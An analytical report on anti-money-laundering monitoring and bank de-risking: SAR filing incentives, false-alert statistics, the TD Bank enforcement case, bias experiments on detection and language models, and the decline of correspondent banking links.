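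US law also favors filing a suspicious activity report (SAR). According to the FFIEC manual, the law protects banks from civil claims over a SAR, even one they had no duty to file. They have no similar protection when they fail to file a required one. Consumer Finance Monitor cites a Bank Policy Institute survey that found a SAR takes 21.41 hours on average, ten times FinCEN's estimate. But deciding not to file also took work. Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports* says that in September 2025 a US Treasury undersecretary acknowledged the industry's complaint that banks had to keep "an increasingly onerous level of documentation" to justify not filing. The following month, FinCEN and the bank regulators stated that no such duty exists (NCUA, 2025).

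The Wolfsberg Group, an association of large international banks, describes the resulting habits in its *Statement on Effective Monitoring for Suspicious Activity, Part I*. It complains of a principle known as "no SAR left behind", under which a bank avoids any change that would have missed a report it had filed. In the example, the ten reports would keep the threshold at $20,000 however many false alerts came with them. The group also notes that tests below the line usually lower the threshold only slightly, by perhaps 10 percent. Such tests can find more of what the rule already catches, but not kinds of laundering that no rule covers. A bank that follows these habits can easily lower a threshold but rarely raise one.

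Some needless alerts come from neglect rather than fear of a fine. Singapore's regulator found that many institutions had no schedule for reviewing their monitoring settings, and a software specialist told Redhead that some mid-sized firms had assumed the "factory settings" would be adequate.

### What examiners look for

The written guidance for American bank examiners is fairly forgiving. The FFIEC manual states that no bank can detect every illicit transaction. It tells examiners to judge how a bank decides whether to file suspicious activity reports, and not to criticise it for failing to file one unless the failure is significant or comes with evidence of bad faith. Examiners check that the bank has enough staff, can explain its thresholds, tests them periodically and has someone independent validate the system.

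John Court, the Bank Policy Institute's general counsel, told a House subcommittee in *Testimony of John Court* (2026) that examiners tolerate no errors, and that they criticised one bank's paperwork after police had commended the bank for the same work. In *Greg Baer Testimony* (2017), Baer, another lobbyist for large banks, said that examiners may not know which suspicious activity reports (SARs) helped the police, so they grade banks on things they can count, such as alerts, SARs and compliance staff. Both men were asking for lighter regulation, and neither offered data. But Redhead, who was not lobbying for banks, reports that FinCEN has fined banks for capping the number of alerts at what their investigators could handle. Banks that see such fines learn that having few alerts can look like an offence.

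### Why most alerts are false

Even a good monitoring system will mostly flag innocent people, because launderers are rare. Suppose a bank has 1,000,000 customers, of whom 0.1 percent, or 1,000, are laundering money. If its software flags 60 percent of the launderers and 1 percent of the other customers, it will produce 600 correct alerts and 9,990 false ones, so about 94 percent of the alerts will be false.

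The industry calls this 94 percent the "false positive rate". In statistics, that term means the share of innocent customers whom the software flags, which here is 1 percent. A reader who confuses the two might think the software flags nearly everyone.

| Invented case | True alerts | False alerts | False-alert share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 600 | 9,990 | 94% |
| Software catches every launderer | 1,000 | 9,990 | 91% |
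| Software flags half as many innocent customers | 600 | 4,995 | 89% |
| Laundering is ten times as common | 6,000 | 9,900 | 62% |

Large improvements in the software barely reduce the share of alerts that are false. For only half of alerts to be false, the bank would have to flag just 0.06 percent of innocent customers while still catching the same 600 launderers. The rarity of launderers is enough to produce a false-alert share above 90 percent, so such a share doesn't prove that a bank set its thresholds low out of fear.

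The effect on customers depends heavily on what the bank does after an alert. If the bank closed the accounts of everyone it flagged, it would remove 600 launderers and 9,990 other people. If careful investigators clear nearly all the innocent customers, they suffer little harm.

No real bank can fill in this table, because it doesn't know how many launderers it has. The 400 that the software missed would not appear in its statistics. It also usually doesn't learn whether the people it reported were guilty. A compliance specialist whom Redhead interviewed contrasted this with fraud, where the victim calls the bank to complain, and said that "launderers don't leave a calling card". Banks call an alert false if an investigator dismissed it and true if it led to a report, which is still only a suspicion.

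### What the counts show

In the best available count, from the Bank Policy Institute, 19 banks reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed just over 640,000 SARs, or one for every 25 alerts. These totals don't show that 96 percent of the alerts were false, because investigators may combine several alerts into one case, as Gerlings and Constantiou note. If each SAR had drawn on three alerts, 12 percent of the alerts would have contributed to a report. Some SARs also start with a tip from staff and involve no alert.

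Redhead's figures cover more countries but are less firm. Drawing on the interviews and industry publications, Redhead puts the share of false alerts at 70 to 95 percent and the share that lead to a report at 2 to 10 percent, though two interviewees had seen reporting rates of 20 to 30 percent. EY (2018), which surveyed banks in late 2017, found that the share of alerts leading to a report had not improved since 2014. Redhead quotes EY's rates as 14 percent in retail banking, 5 percent for corporate customers and 0.2 percent in capital markets. Interviewees estimated that 50 to 60 percent of referrals from branch staff led to a report. Staff can see the customer and rule out obvious explanations before referring anyone, but they see only a small part of a bank's transactions.

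Official statistics count suspicious activity reports (SARs) but don't cover the earlier stages of monitoring. FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026) gives 4.8 million SARs, up from 4.3 million in fiscal 2022. Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026), also citing FinCEN, gives 4.105 million for 2025, of which banks and credit unions filed 2.193 million. The fiscal year starts three months before the calendar year, which seems too little to explain a gap of almost 700,000, so the two series should not be mixed. Both show an increase, but as the Italian evidence in the previous section showed, we can't tell from a rising number of reports whether their quality is falling.

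FinCEN's figures show that many investigations involve suspicious activity reports (SARs), but few SARs lead to an investigation. In fiscal 2025, about 70 percent of the criminal cases that the US tax authority opened had a main subject with a SAR on file, and about 10 percent began with a SAR. The subjects of five FBI programmes, covering financial crime, terrorism, organised drug crime, corruption and transnational gangs, appeared in about 20,000 SARs that year, or 0.4 percent of the total. This share understates the use of SARs, because 464 agencies can search the database and a report may prove useful years later.

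Other estimates of how many reports get used are also low. In the Bank Policy Institute survey, among banks that kept such records, the median share of SARs that drew a follow-up inquiry was 4 percent. Police can read a report without contacting the bank, so this too is an undercount. Redhead cites a 2017 Europol survey in which about 10 percent of reports in the European Union had immediate value to investigators, and former senior officers who put the share at 1 to 2 percent. FinCEN's survey of its users found that 91 percent of those who search the data consider it valuable, although FinCEN warns that a low response rate may make the results less useful. These findings are consistent, because an archive in which most entries are never needed can still be very useful to the people who search it, and they don't bear the cost of the needless entries.

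### Where the "95 percent" comes from

Articles and sales material often state that 95 percent of AML alerts are false. The figure is hard to trace to any measurement. Gerlings and Constantiou give it as 95 to 98 percent in one place and over 90 percent in another, crediting both to a 2020 article by Han and colleagues. Jensen and Iosifidis write that the share "can be" over 98 percent, also citing someone else. *Detecting Financial Crimes*, a white paper on Columbia University's website, gives 90 to 95 percent "on average", with a footnote. Redhead's table of estimates draws on four publications from the consultancies EY, PwC, Bain and McKinsey. The oldest is PwC's, from September 2010.

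The 95 percent figure for false alerts, which writers use to describe today's software, may go back to consultants' impressions from before the term "de-risking" was in use. Consultancies also earn money by helping banks reduce false alerts, which gives them a reason to choose a striking figure. The figure is probably roughly right for large American banks, because the Bank Policy Institute's totals suggest a similar rate. But those totals are from 2017 and cover 19 banks, and the figure has no known basis as an average for all banks. Even an exact figure would not show how many innocent people lose their accounts, since an alert that an investigator dismisses may have no consequences.

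### From repeated reports to a closed account

American rules push a bank to consider closing an account after filing a suspicious activity report (SAR), but do not require it to. The FFIEC manual says that banks should have procedures for customers who are the subject of repeated SARs, including criteria for whether and when to close the account, but it leaves each bank to decide how many reports are too many.

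A bank can file repeated SARs on a customer who has done nothing new. Under the timetable that American regulators set out in October 2025, a bank that finds the restaurant owner's deposits suspicious files its first SAR by day 30. It then reviews the next 90 days and, if the deposits have continued, files again by day 150. A third report could follow by day 240. If the bank reviews accounts after three SARs, she could face closure within eight months for depositing her takings every Monday. The second and third reports would look like further evidence against her, though she had only continued her normal business. According to Court, the October 2025 guidance lets banks choose a different schedule, so this may become less common.

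FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024) reports that after TD Bank had filed a certain number of suspicious activity reports on a customer, it left an investigator to decide whether to "demarket" the customer, the bank's term for closing the account. The bank had no process for milder steps, such as restricting what the customer could do. In early 2019, as investigators began to clear a backlog of alerts, requests to close accounts rose by 62.5 percent. Many of those customers may have been criminals, but requests rose because the bank was reviewing more alerts, not because its customers had become more suspicious. This is the clearest public evidence that the number of closures depends partly on how many alerts a bank raises and reviews.

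A "high risk" label can lead a bank to close an account, just as a suspicious activity report (SAR) can. Court testified that banks give ordinary customers this label to satisfy examiners, and that the extra checks and enforcement risk then generally make it "infeasible to retain the customer". Only about 6 percent of high-risk customers were the subject of a SAR, so most people who lost an account this way would have had no report against them. However, Court gave no numbers, and banks have an interest in blaming examiners.

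Banks also face some pressure to keep accounts open. FinCEN encourages banks to consider closer monitoring or limits on an account before closing it. Police sometimes ask a bank to keep a suspect's account open so they can watch it, though the bank makes the final decision.

Because SARs are secret, the customer can do little to influence any of this. The FFIEC manual bars a bank from revealing even that no report exists, and if a court subpoenas a SAR for a private lawsuit, the bank must refuse to provide it. The secrecy has a good reason, since a launderer who knew of a report would move the money. But the restaurant owner can't correct a mistake that nobody may tell her about. An investigator can ask her where the cash comes from without mentioning a report, and that may be her only chance to explain.

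The bank rarely discovers its mistakes either. The American Bankers Association says that a bank typically hears nothing after submitting a SAR. If the police looked at the restaurant owner's file and found nothing wrong, the report would still count towards the bank's total. The secrecy also limits research, because outsiders can't match closed accounts with SARs to work out how often one led to the other.

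### TD Bank: the bank that looked away

TD Bank, the American arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion and the tenth-largest bank in the United States, deliberately left most of its transactions unmonitored, so not all banks can fear penalties as much as their lobbyists suggest. In October 2024 it agreed to pay American authorities $3.1 billion (ABA Banking Journal, 2024). Its automated monitoring left out 92 percent of its transaction volume between January 2018 and April 2024, according to the Department of Justice's *United States of America v. TD Bank, N.A*. Measured by value, the gap was 74 percent, or $18.3 trillion, according to the International Compliance Association's *The high price of negligence*. The unmonitored payments included nearly all domestic electronic transfers between banks and most cheques.

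According to FinCEN's order, TD Bank managers worked under what they called a "flat cost paradigm", which meant that spending on AML should not grow even though the bank did. By 2018, more than 70,000 alerts were waiting for review, and new rules would have added to them. TD Bank has admitted only the facts in its plea agreements with the Justice Department, and neither admits nor denies the rest of the order.

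The bank therefore tuned its system to produce less work. When staff proposed updating the list of high-risk countries, managers approved only changes that would keep the number of false alerts the same or reduce it, so staff could remove countries from the list but not add any. Adding all the missing countries to the rules for cash machines would have raised monthly alerts by more than 250 percent. Between 2017 and 2021, staff proposed six new monitoring scenarios and the bank introduced none. It monitored payments through Zelle, an app for sending money to friends, with rules written for wire transfers. One of these rules raised an alert only when an account received at least $10,000 in five business days, although Zelle let a customer send no more than $10,000 in 30 days. In late 2021, AML managers called any new scenario that was not absolutely required "regrettable spend".

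One criminal network moved more than $400 million through the bank, and its leader gave gift cards to employees. The bank was slow to close accounts even after it had decided to drop the customers, and more than $5 billion flowed into accounts awaiting closure between 2018 and 2021. It also discovered that it had never given 1.6 million customers a risk score. A small sample suggested that more than 200,000 of them might be high-risk, but a committee of senior executives recommended against any special effort to deal with them.

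TD Bank's case disproves the claim that fear of penalties makes every bank raise too many alerts. It fits better with the calculation in the previous section, in which a bank weighs the cost of monitoring against the penalty it expects. FinCEN says that TD Bank spent "an order of magnitude less than its peers". The banks in the 2018 survey spent an average of about $126 million each. If TD Bank's peers typically spent that much each year and TD Bank spent a tenth of it, it saved roughly $1.1 billion over ten years. That saving would have outweighed the risk of a $3.1 billion penalty if the chance of getting caught was below about 37 percent. This estimate is very crude, and it leaves out the limit that regulators placed on the bank's growth, which may hurt the bank more than the fines, according to a commentary in Financial Services Perspectives (2024).

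A theory that explains both too many alerts and too few could explain any result, but the timing of TD Bank's changes gives it some support. The bank introduced a Zelle scenario in February 2023, more than two years after staff had asked for one, and by then it knew that regulators and police were examining its AML work. It nearly doubled its AML staff in the six months to May 2024. The risk of laundering had existed for years, but the chance of a penalty had changed. However, FinCEN had penalised the bank in 2013 for failing to report a fraudster's transactions, and the bank still held spending flat a few years later. Either the earlier penalty was too small to matter or the bank's managers soon stopped worrying about it.

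The managers' own interests may explain more than the bank's. The two TD Bank officials in charge of AML listed keeping costs flat among their accomplishments in their annual self-assessments. The savings appeared in each year's budget, while the penalty came later and fell mainly on shareholders. These officials had a personal incentive to avoid spending money, which led to a very different system from the one in the previous section's example, where a compliance officer had every reason to refuse a doubtful customer.

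TD Bank's failure to monitor trillions of dollars in transactions did not protect its customers from losing their accounts. In the same years, the bank closed accounts after repeated SARs. Now that it is filling the gaps, it will have far more alerts to investigate, and it estimated that it would need almost three times as many AML staff. If closure requests rise with the number of alerts investigated, as they did in 2019, more customers will lose their accounts, including some who have done nothing wrong.

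## What experiments on detection models show about who gets flagged

A rule that flags cash deposits between $7,000 and $10,000 treats a restaurant owner and a student alike. A machine-learning model can tell them apart because it learns from past cases which combinations of facts were associated with suspicion. Banks rarely publish their tests of such models, so most of the public evidence comes from tests on simulated customers.

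### How a detector learns

Researchers train a detection model on a table of past cases. Each row lists facts about a customer or a payment, such as amounts, dates, countries and earlier alerts, and labels the case as suspicious or not. The software adjusts its formula until its scores match the labels as closely as possible. It then scores new payments, and those above a threshold become alerts. To check the model, researchers run it on labelled cases held back from training.

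Courts confirm few cases of laundering, so good labels are scarce. Models usually learn to predict suspicious activity reports (SARs) instead (Goldar, Sandve and Jullum, 2026, *Beyond Defensive Reporting*). Jensen and Iosifidis describe two such projects. One used 6,113 alerts from an American institution, which had reported 34 of them. The other, at a Norwegian bank, labelled 750 reported transactions as illicit and about 32,000 others as lawful. Half of those others had never raised an alert, so presumably nobody had looked into them. The Norwegian model also used a customer's earlier alerts as an input, so past suspicion could count against the same person twice.

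Suppose a bank has 10,000 customers from each of two countries, and 100 in each group are laundering money. Its investigators have always looked harder at the first group, so they have reported 60 of its launderers and only 20 of the second group's. A model trained on those reports will rate customers from the first country as three times as risky, even though both groups launder at the same rate. Testing the model on cases held back from training won't reveal the mistake, because their labels have the same bias. If the bank then sends more of the first group's payments to investigators, next year's labels will be even more lopsided.

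Goldar and colleagues trained models on real records from Fremtind, a Norwegian insurer. They used 148 claims that the company had refused and reported as suspected laundering, and a sample of the roughly 2.5 million it had never investigated, with no more than one claim per customer. The best model ranked almost two-thirds of the reported claims among the most suspicious 2 to 6 percent. But according to public court records, none of the 148 has led to a prosecution for money laundering. In one case, the investigator didn't ask for bank statements that might have shown where the customer's money came from. The number of investigated claims also varied over time, possibly because of staffing or pressure from regulators, and the researchers had to adjust the data to keep the model from simply learning the busy periods.

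Simulated data avoid this problem, since whoever writes the simulation decides which accounts launder money. But the simulation may contain the same patterns that the model is trained to look for, so the model can do better than it would against real launderers. *Network Analytics for Anti-Money Laundering* (2024) calls this detection bias. *AMLgentex* (2025) presents a simulator that adds labelling errors to make the task more realistic, including wrong labels on accounts close to a launderer's.

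### An experiment that changes the sender's country

If a model flags more payments from one country than from another, the reason could be the country itself or how its account holders use their accounts. Multerer, Inchingolo and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two causes in *Counterfactual Methods for Detecting Unfairness in Anti-Money Laundering Algorithms*. One of the six researchers works for the bank UBS, and the others are at IDSIA, a Swiss research institute.

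The researchers used simulated data from IBM with 5,078,345 transactions over 18 days, of which 5,177, or about 0.1 percent, are laundering. The data had no customer details, so they added two. They treated each account's country as a protected attribute, meaning a characteristic that should not by itself determine a decision. They also added a measure of how busy the account is, which combines its number of transactions with their total value. They treated this measure as a mediator, meaning that the country influences it and it in turn influences the model.

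Four measures show what happens when the researchers change the country and leave the trained model as it is. Let Y(c, d) be the model's decision, 1 for a flag and 0 for none, when the sender's country is c and the account behaves as it would if its country were d. E means the average over all transactions. For a country a and a reference country b:

- Total effect = E[Y(a, a)] − E[Y(b, b)]
- Natural direct effect = E[Y(a, b)] − E[Y(b, b)]
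- Natural indirect effect = E[Y(a, a)] − E[Y(a, b)]
- Flip rate = the share of transactions whose original decision differs from Y(b, b)

In an invented example, 20 percent of accounts in country b are busy, compared with 50 percent in country a. The model flags 1 percent of payments from quiet accounts and 3 percent from busy ones in b, and 2 percent and 6 percent in a. It would flag 14 in 1,000 payments if every sender were from b, and 40 if every sender were from a. If the senders had a's label but b's behaviour, it would flag 28. The total effect is therefore 26 per 1,000, of which 14 is the direct effect of the label and 12 is the indirect effect of behaviour.

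The direct effect concerns customers who behave identically and differ only in their country. Multerer and colleagues generally regard this effect as unfair, but think the indirect effect may be acceptable because banks have good reason to look at behaviour. The flip rate counts changes in both directions, so it can be high even when the total effect is zero.

### What the three models did

The researchers trained each model twice, with and without the added country and behaviour data. XGBoost builds a series of small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. It represents what one bank might run on its own records. The other two models, GNN-GIN and GNN-PNA, are graph neural networks, which treat accounts as points and payments as links between them. They can trace money across all 30,470 simulated banks, which no real bank can do.

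Accuracy here means F1, a score between 0 and 1 that combines precision (the share of flags that are correct) with recall (the share of laundering the model flags). The effects in the table are relative to the share of payments each model flags when every sender is American, so a direct effect of 1.0 would mean the country label alone doubles the flags. The last column shows the number of direct effects above 0.3 or below -0.3.

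| Model | F1 without and with the added data | Flip rate | Median direct effect | Median indirect effect | Countries with a large direct effect, of 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 0.15, 0.19 | 0.15% | −0.01 | 0.51 | 3 |
| GNN-GIN | 0.20, 0.42 | 0.21% | −0.14 | −0.14 | 13 |
| GNN-PNA | 0.56, 0.58 | 0.14% | 0.09 | −0.15 | 5 |

The flip rates are best compared with the share of payments that the models flag, which is also tiny. With every sender set to American, XGBoost flags about 0.25 percent of payments, GNN-GIN about 0.09 percent and GNN-PNA about 0.04 percent. The paper prints these figures without a percent sign, but only percentages fit its other results. Some of the flips in the graph networks are artefacts, because changing so many labels at once also changes how the software scales its inputs, so even payments that were already American sometimes flipped.

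GNN-GIN gained most from the added data and also relied most on the country label. Labelling every sender as Saudi raised its flags from about 9 to about 51 per 10,000 payments. In this simulation, 0.45 percent of payments from accounts labelled Saudi were laundering, against 0.10 percent for American ones, so the model had found a real pattern in its data. But it also penalised the French label, with a direct effect of 1.71, although accounts labelled French had the same laundering rate as American ones. The country names are only illustrative, and these results do not describe the real countries.

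Multerer and colleagues conclude that fairness violations tend to be more pronounced in models that benefit most from the added data. Three models are weak evidence for a tendency, and this one depends almost entirely on GNN-GIN. XGBoost gained slightly more than GNN-PNA but had fewer large direct effects. The researchers also added country and behaviour together, so we can't tell how much of GNN-GIN's gain came from country. GNN-PNA was the most accurate of the three and made little use of either country or behaviour, so a bank may not have to accept unfairness to get accuracy.

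The way the researchers assigned countries also makes the results less certain. They matched words in the simulated banks' names to countries and, where that failed, used the currency in which the bank most often sent money. The models' inputs also included each payment's currency, which stayed the same when the researchers changed the country. A model that flags payments in a certain currency more often could therefore disadvantage a country's customers without the test showing a direct effect of country. None of the countries was on an official high-risk list, so the experiment also leaves out the places where de-risking is most likely.

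The decision to accept behaviour as a reason for flagging matters even more for de-risking. With XGBoost, the median country drew about 50% more flags than the United States, and almost all of the difference came through behaviour. A migrant who sends money home every month uses her account differently from her neighbours because of where her family lives. A model that flagged her for this would show almost no direct effect and would pass the test, but she would still face more alerts.

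### Hiding the group from the model

Removing sensitive information such as gender from a model's training data doesn't reliably reduce bias. Kamalaruban, Drage and colleagues (2024) tested models that detect card fraud, a problem related to money laundering, on two simulated data sets in *Evaluating Fairness in Transaction Fraud Models*. They trained the models with and without each cardholder's gender. Leaving it out did not reduce the bias, probably because other information in the data was correlated with gender.

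The experiments also showed that the usual way of measuring gaps, subtracting one group's false-alarm rate from the other's, hides large differences when alerts are rare. If a model wrongly flags 0.2 percent of women's payments and 0.1 percent of men's, the gap is a tenth of a percentage point, but the women's rate is twice the men's. Differences in false alarms looked negligible in the tests until the researchers divided each gap by the higher of the two rates. In one data set, fraud was almost equally common among men and women, so different fraud rates are unlikely to explain the gap there.

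In *Explainable and fair anti money laundering models using a reproducible SHAP framework*, Mazumder (2026) trained two kinds of money-laundering detection model on 10,000 simulated records. The models caught suspicious cases at different rates depending on age and on proxies for region, and adjusting the thresholds afterwards reduced these gaps. The fairness measure used, equal opportunity, covers only cases that really are suspicious. Two groups can score equally on it even if innocent members of one group are flagged far more often, and these false alerts matter most for de-risking.

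One real institution's model for detecting money mules (people who pass on criminals' money through their own accounts) excludes gender and ethnicity but uses age, country of residence, and where money comes from and goes. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (2026) warns that these inputs can act as proxies for the excluded characteristics and recommends regular reviews.

### Language models as reviewers

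Language models can read the text in a customer's file as well as numerical data, so researchers have begun to test whether they can do an investigator's first review. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) required a language model to cite evidence for its reasoning, then checked whether changing the key facts changed its decision. Their main data set contains 20,000 simulated alerts, modelled on a bank's confidential records.

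Simple rules would escalate about 4,330 alerts to catch 780 of every 1,000 that deserve escalation (precision 0.18, recall 0.78). The full system would escalate about 1,420 to catch 750 (precision 0.53, recall 0.75). Without the supporting evidence, the language model did much worse than the full system, and worse than ordinary machine learning, with a precision of 0.31 and a recall of 0.60. Only 62 percent of the evidence it cited existed in the file. Torres and colleagues did not report whether errors fell more heavily on some groups of customers.

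*JevRisk* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to rate each customer as a whole. Ordinary software first checks the customer's payments for red flags. The model then takes the results and the customer's profile and gives the probability that the customer is a high money-laundering risk and the probability that the customer's occupation "in itself" makes them one. The customer's score is the product of the two probabilities.

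One experiment tested a detection system on simulated customers of the Canadian bank Scotiabank, labeled with the bank's own risk ratings. When given a high-risk customer and one who was not, the system ranked the high-risk customer higher 92 percent of the time, compared with 83 percent for a simple count of red flags. In one pair of customers with the same red flag, a teacher had received a small transfer from abroad, and an unemployed customer had sent out five times as much money as came in. The system gave the teacher a score of 0.002 and the unemployed customer 0.041. Scoring all 195,789 customers cost about $9.

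The occupation question accounts for part of this success. The answer to it alone ranked customers slightly better than the red flags did, and without it the system's figure falls from 92 to 90 percent. Because the system multiplies the answers, a customer's occupation can also outweigh their payments. Suppose the model rates a dentist's payments as very suspicious (0.8) but the job as harmless (0.05), and a scrap dealer's payments as fairly normal (0.2) but the job as risky (0.8). The dealer scores 0.16 and the dentist 0.04, so the bank would review the dealer first.

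Yang and colleagues did not train the system on any of Scotiabank's ratings, yet it largely agreed with them. A bank that stops using past labels may therefore still inherit old ideas about risky occupations, because a language model can pick them up from its training text. The agreement also doesn't show that the bank's ratings were right. The researchers withheld gender from the model but did not test for bias between protected groups.

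*MortarBench* (2026) found a similar effect from names in language models that review mortgage applications. It inserted deposits into bank statements, changing only the sender's name, and asked the models which deposits could be of foreign origin. On average, the models picked out deposits with non-English personal names 58 percentage points more often than those with English ones. A purpose-built agent reduced the gap to 33 points. The study did not test AML reviews, but an AML reviewer that made the same guess and treated foreign money as a risk would raise suspicion about customers because of the names of relatives who send them money.

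Human investigators usually make the final decision on an alert, although a persuasive summary may sway them. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* lists this among the risks of its system, in which a language model explains each alert to the analyst.

### Would better detection keep accounts open?

Better detection could make risky customers cheaper to keep. In the exit formula, fewer false alerts reduce the checking cost K, and catching more laundering reduces q, the chance of a penalty. The figures from Torres and colleagues support the first step, at least on simulated data. It is less clear how much real banks have gained. El Harras and Salahddine (2025), in *Tracking financial crime through code and law*, reviewed 33 studies from 2020 to 2024 and called the replacement of rules by machine learning "more of an aspiration than a current reality".

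Cheaper checks would save only some accounts. The island bank in the earlier example brought in $60,000 a year but carried an expected penalty of $100,000, so its correspondent would drop it even if checking were free. The smaller bank brought in $30,000, cost $40,000 to check and carried no risk of a penalty, so its correspondent would keep it if checking cost a quarter less. But much of that money goes to learning about the respondent's owners, supervision and controls, and sorting alerts faster doesn't reduce that work.

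The same example has ten money transfer operators, nine harmless and one dangerous. Keeping a harmless one earns the bank $10,000 a year, and keeping the dangerous one costs it $890,000. Suppose a model never flags a harmless operator but catches the dangerous one only 75 percent of the time, the recall that Torres and colleagues achieved. If the bank keeps every operator the model clears, it earns $90,000 from the harmless nine but has an expected loss of $222,500 from the dangerous one, so it does better by dropping all ten. The model would have to catch the dangerous operator about 90 percent of the time before the bank could profit from keeping the operators it clears. With penalties this large, detection can improve substantially without changing the number of exits.

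Better detection can also lead to more account closures, because a bank that finds more suspicious activity has more customers to consider dropping, as TD Bank did while it cleared its backlog of alerts.

### Does finer scoring make exclusion by group more exact?

GNN-GIN's use of the country label and JevRisk's use of occupation both show that a score that appears to be about one person can contain a judgment about a group. The experiments with gender and currency suggest that a bank can't prevent this by deleting one column of data. Still, the teacher in the JevRisk example fared better than she would have under a count of red flags, because the model scored her transfer in context. Finer scoring shifts suspicion between people in the same category as well as between categories, and people with steady jobs and long records probably benefit most.

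Whether a detection model makes exclusion worse depends on what it replaces. A rule about cash deposits doesn't take nationality into account, so replacing it with a model that does adds a group penalty. If a bank has already closed every money transfer operator's account, a model can't exclude that group any further, and even a crude score might let some operators back in. The experiments support the worry about group penalties more directly than the hope of fewer account closures, because they measured the use of country and occupation but not decisions to close accounts.

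No published experiment seems to measure how often customers lose their accounts. Researchers mostly judge systems by accuracy and speed. Ye, Laxman and colleagues (2026) report in *Blazing AML* that their system matched an earlier system's F1 score while running 210 to 333 times faster. *AMLBench* (2026) measures how many of the relevant transfers AI agents find when they trace money through 24 real cryptocurrency incidents. Goldar and colleagues come closest to measuring harm to customers, because their model predicts which claims the insurer will refuse, but they did not study what happened to the customers afterwards.

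A bank could run the missing experiment with records it already has. If it introduced a new model in some branches a year before others, it could compare account closures per 1,000 customers between the two groups of branches, by customers' country of birth and line of business. It would also need to count rejected applicants, since a bank that rejects more people will have fewer accounts to close later.

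## How many banking relationships ended, and the dispute about why

Few banks publish how many customers they drop, but SWIFT, the network that carries most cross-border payment messages, is the source of a public count of the links between banks in different countries. Rice and von Peter (2020), in *On the global retreat of correspondent banks*, used this count to show that the number of links fell by 20 percent between 2011 and 2018, even though the value of payments rose. Hardly anyone disputes the fall, but people disagree about its cause, and the count does not record why any link ended.

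### How to count a relationship

CPMI, the committee of central banks that published the statistics, treats payments from Britain to France as one corridor and payments from France to Britain as another. It calls a corridor active if at least one payment message went along it in the year. For each corridor, it counts the foreign banks that received messages from banks in the sending country. These banks are the sending country's active correspondents, and its total is the sum of these counts across all its corridors.

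Suppose an island has two banks. Both send payment messages to the same three banks in New York, and one also sends them to a bank in Sydney. The island has two outgoing corridors and four active correspondents. If one of the New York banks drops the first island bank but keeps the second, the number of active correspondents stays at four, although the first island bank has lost an account. If it drops both, the number falls to three. If the same New York bank also receives messages from 60 other countries, it is counted 61 times in the world total, which would fall by 61 if that bank left the business.

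The count is also based on messages, not accounts. A bank sometimes sends a customer's payment instruction straight to the receiving bank while the money travels by another route. Rice and von Peter warn that such messages can make two banks look like correspondents when neither holds an account for the other. Because SWIFT identifies some branches and subsidiaries separately, a bank that merges two foreign offices can also reduce the count without dropping any correspondent.

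### The decline from 2011 to 2022

In a 2018 progress report, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators for the G20 governments, measured a fall of 15.5 percent between January 2011 and the end of 2017. The fall had reached 22 percent by 2019, according to CPMI's *New correspondent banking data* (2020), and about 25 percent by 2020, according to BIS's *Correspondent banking trends persisted in 2020, even as payment landscape changed*. By 2022 it was about 30 percent, according to *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* (2023), an article from Australia's central bank.

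Over the same period, payments grew. From 2011 to 2019, message volume rose by roughly 45 percent and the value of payments by 22 percent. By 2022, the increases since 2011 had reached 61 and 37 percent. The average active correspondent therefore handled almost twice as many messages in 2019 as in 2011, and about 2.3 times as many in 2022. The number of corridors fell more slowly than the number of correspondents. Rice and von Peter give a fall from 10,800 to 9,800 corridors between 2011 and 2018, and CPMI put the loss at roughly 12 percent by 2019.

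The losses varied widely by region. The table uses figures from CPMI (2023) for foreign banks that received messages from each region, first in all currencies and then in dollars only.

| Region | Change 2011–22, all currencies | Change 2011–22, dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Melanesia (Fiji, Papua New Guinea, Vanuatu and others) | −63% | −76% |
| Polynesia (Samoa, Tonga and others) | −54% | −66% |
| Caribbean | −52% | −51% |
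| South America | −51% | −54% |
| Western Europe | −31% | −38% |
| Western Africa | −23% | −30% |
| Middle Africa | −21% | −34% |
| Northern America | −19% | −19% |

The average number of countries that Melanesian countries exchanged payments with directly also fell by 51 percent, and in Polynesia and the Caribbean it fell by 46 percent. A bank in these regions that loses its account in London, for example, may now have no other bank in Britain to send payments through.

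Middle Africa lost a smaller share of its correspondents than Western Europe did, even though it contains some of the world's poorest and worst-governed countries. If banks had simply withdrawn from poor and risky places, its share should have been among the highest.

Most countries still had plenty of correspondents after the losses. An earlier edition of CPMI's *New correspondent banking data* found that the majority of jurisdictions had more than 100. The whole of Micronesia had 23 in 2022, and a number that small can change by a large percentage from year to year. It rose 32 percent in 2018 and fell 35 percent in 2019.

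### What the count cannot show

The public series stops at 2022. CPMI had promised the Financial Stability Board an annual review until 2023, and it ended the series after fulfilling that promise. Smets (2025), in *Cross-border payments*, a speech by a senior economist at the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), still showed the decline with a chart that ended in 2022. Claims that the retreat has slowed or sped up since 2022 are based on something other than this count. The Pacific Islands Forum's *2025 Annual Report for the Pacific Strengthening Correspondent Banking Relationships Project* (2025) also relied on publicly available data when it described the number of correspondents as "unsustainably low".

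A large fall in the number of banking relationships doesn't necessarily mean that a country is in trouble. *Correspondent Banking in the South Pacific* compares the figures for seven countries with assessments by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). Timor-Leste had the largest fall, 78 percent, but the IMF saw no sign of pressure on its banks. Fiji lost 66 percent and faced no significant pressure either, partly because most banks there belong to large foreign groups and can use their parents' connections. Tonga had the smallest fall of the seven, 49 percent, but two of its small banks had recently lost their dollar accounts.

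Figures for single countries are also unreliable. CPMI gives Fiji's loss as 66 percent in one table and 34 percent in another. The first table shows Montserrat losing 20 percent of its correspondents, while the second shows it gaining 47 percent. CPMI doesn't explain the difference. The regional pattern is probably reliable, but one small country's percentage isn't reliable enough to base an argument on.

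The count also doesn't track payments from start to finish. If a bank in country A pays a bank in country B directly, one message crosses a border. If A's bank loses that correspondent and sends the payment through country C, two messages do. Losing a relationship can therefore raise the number of messages, so the growth in volume is less reassuring than it looks. Rice and von Peter say they can't tell how much of the growth came from longer chains and how much from more trade and finance.

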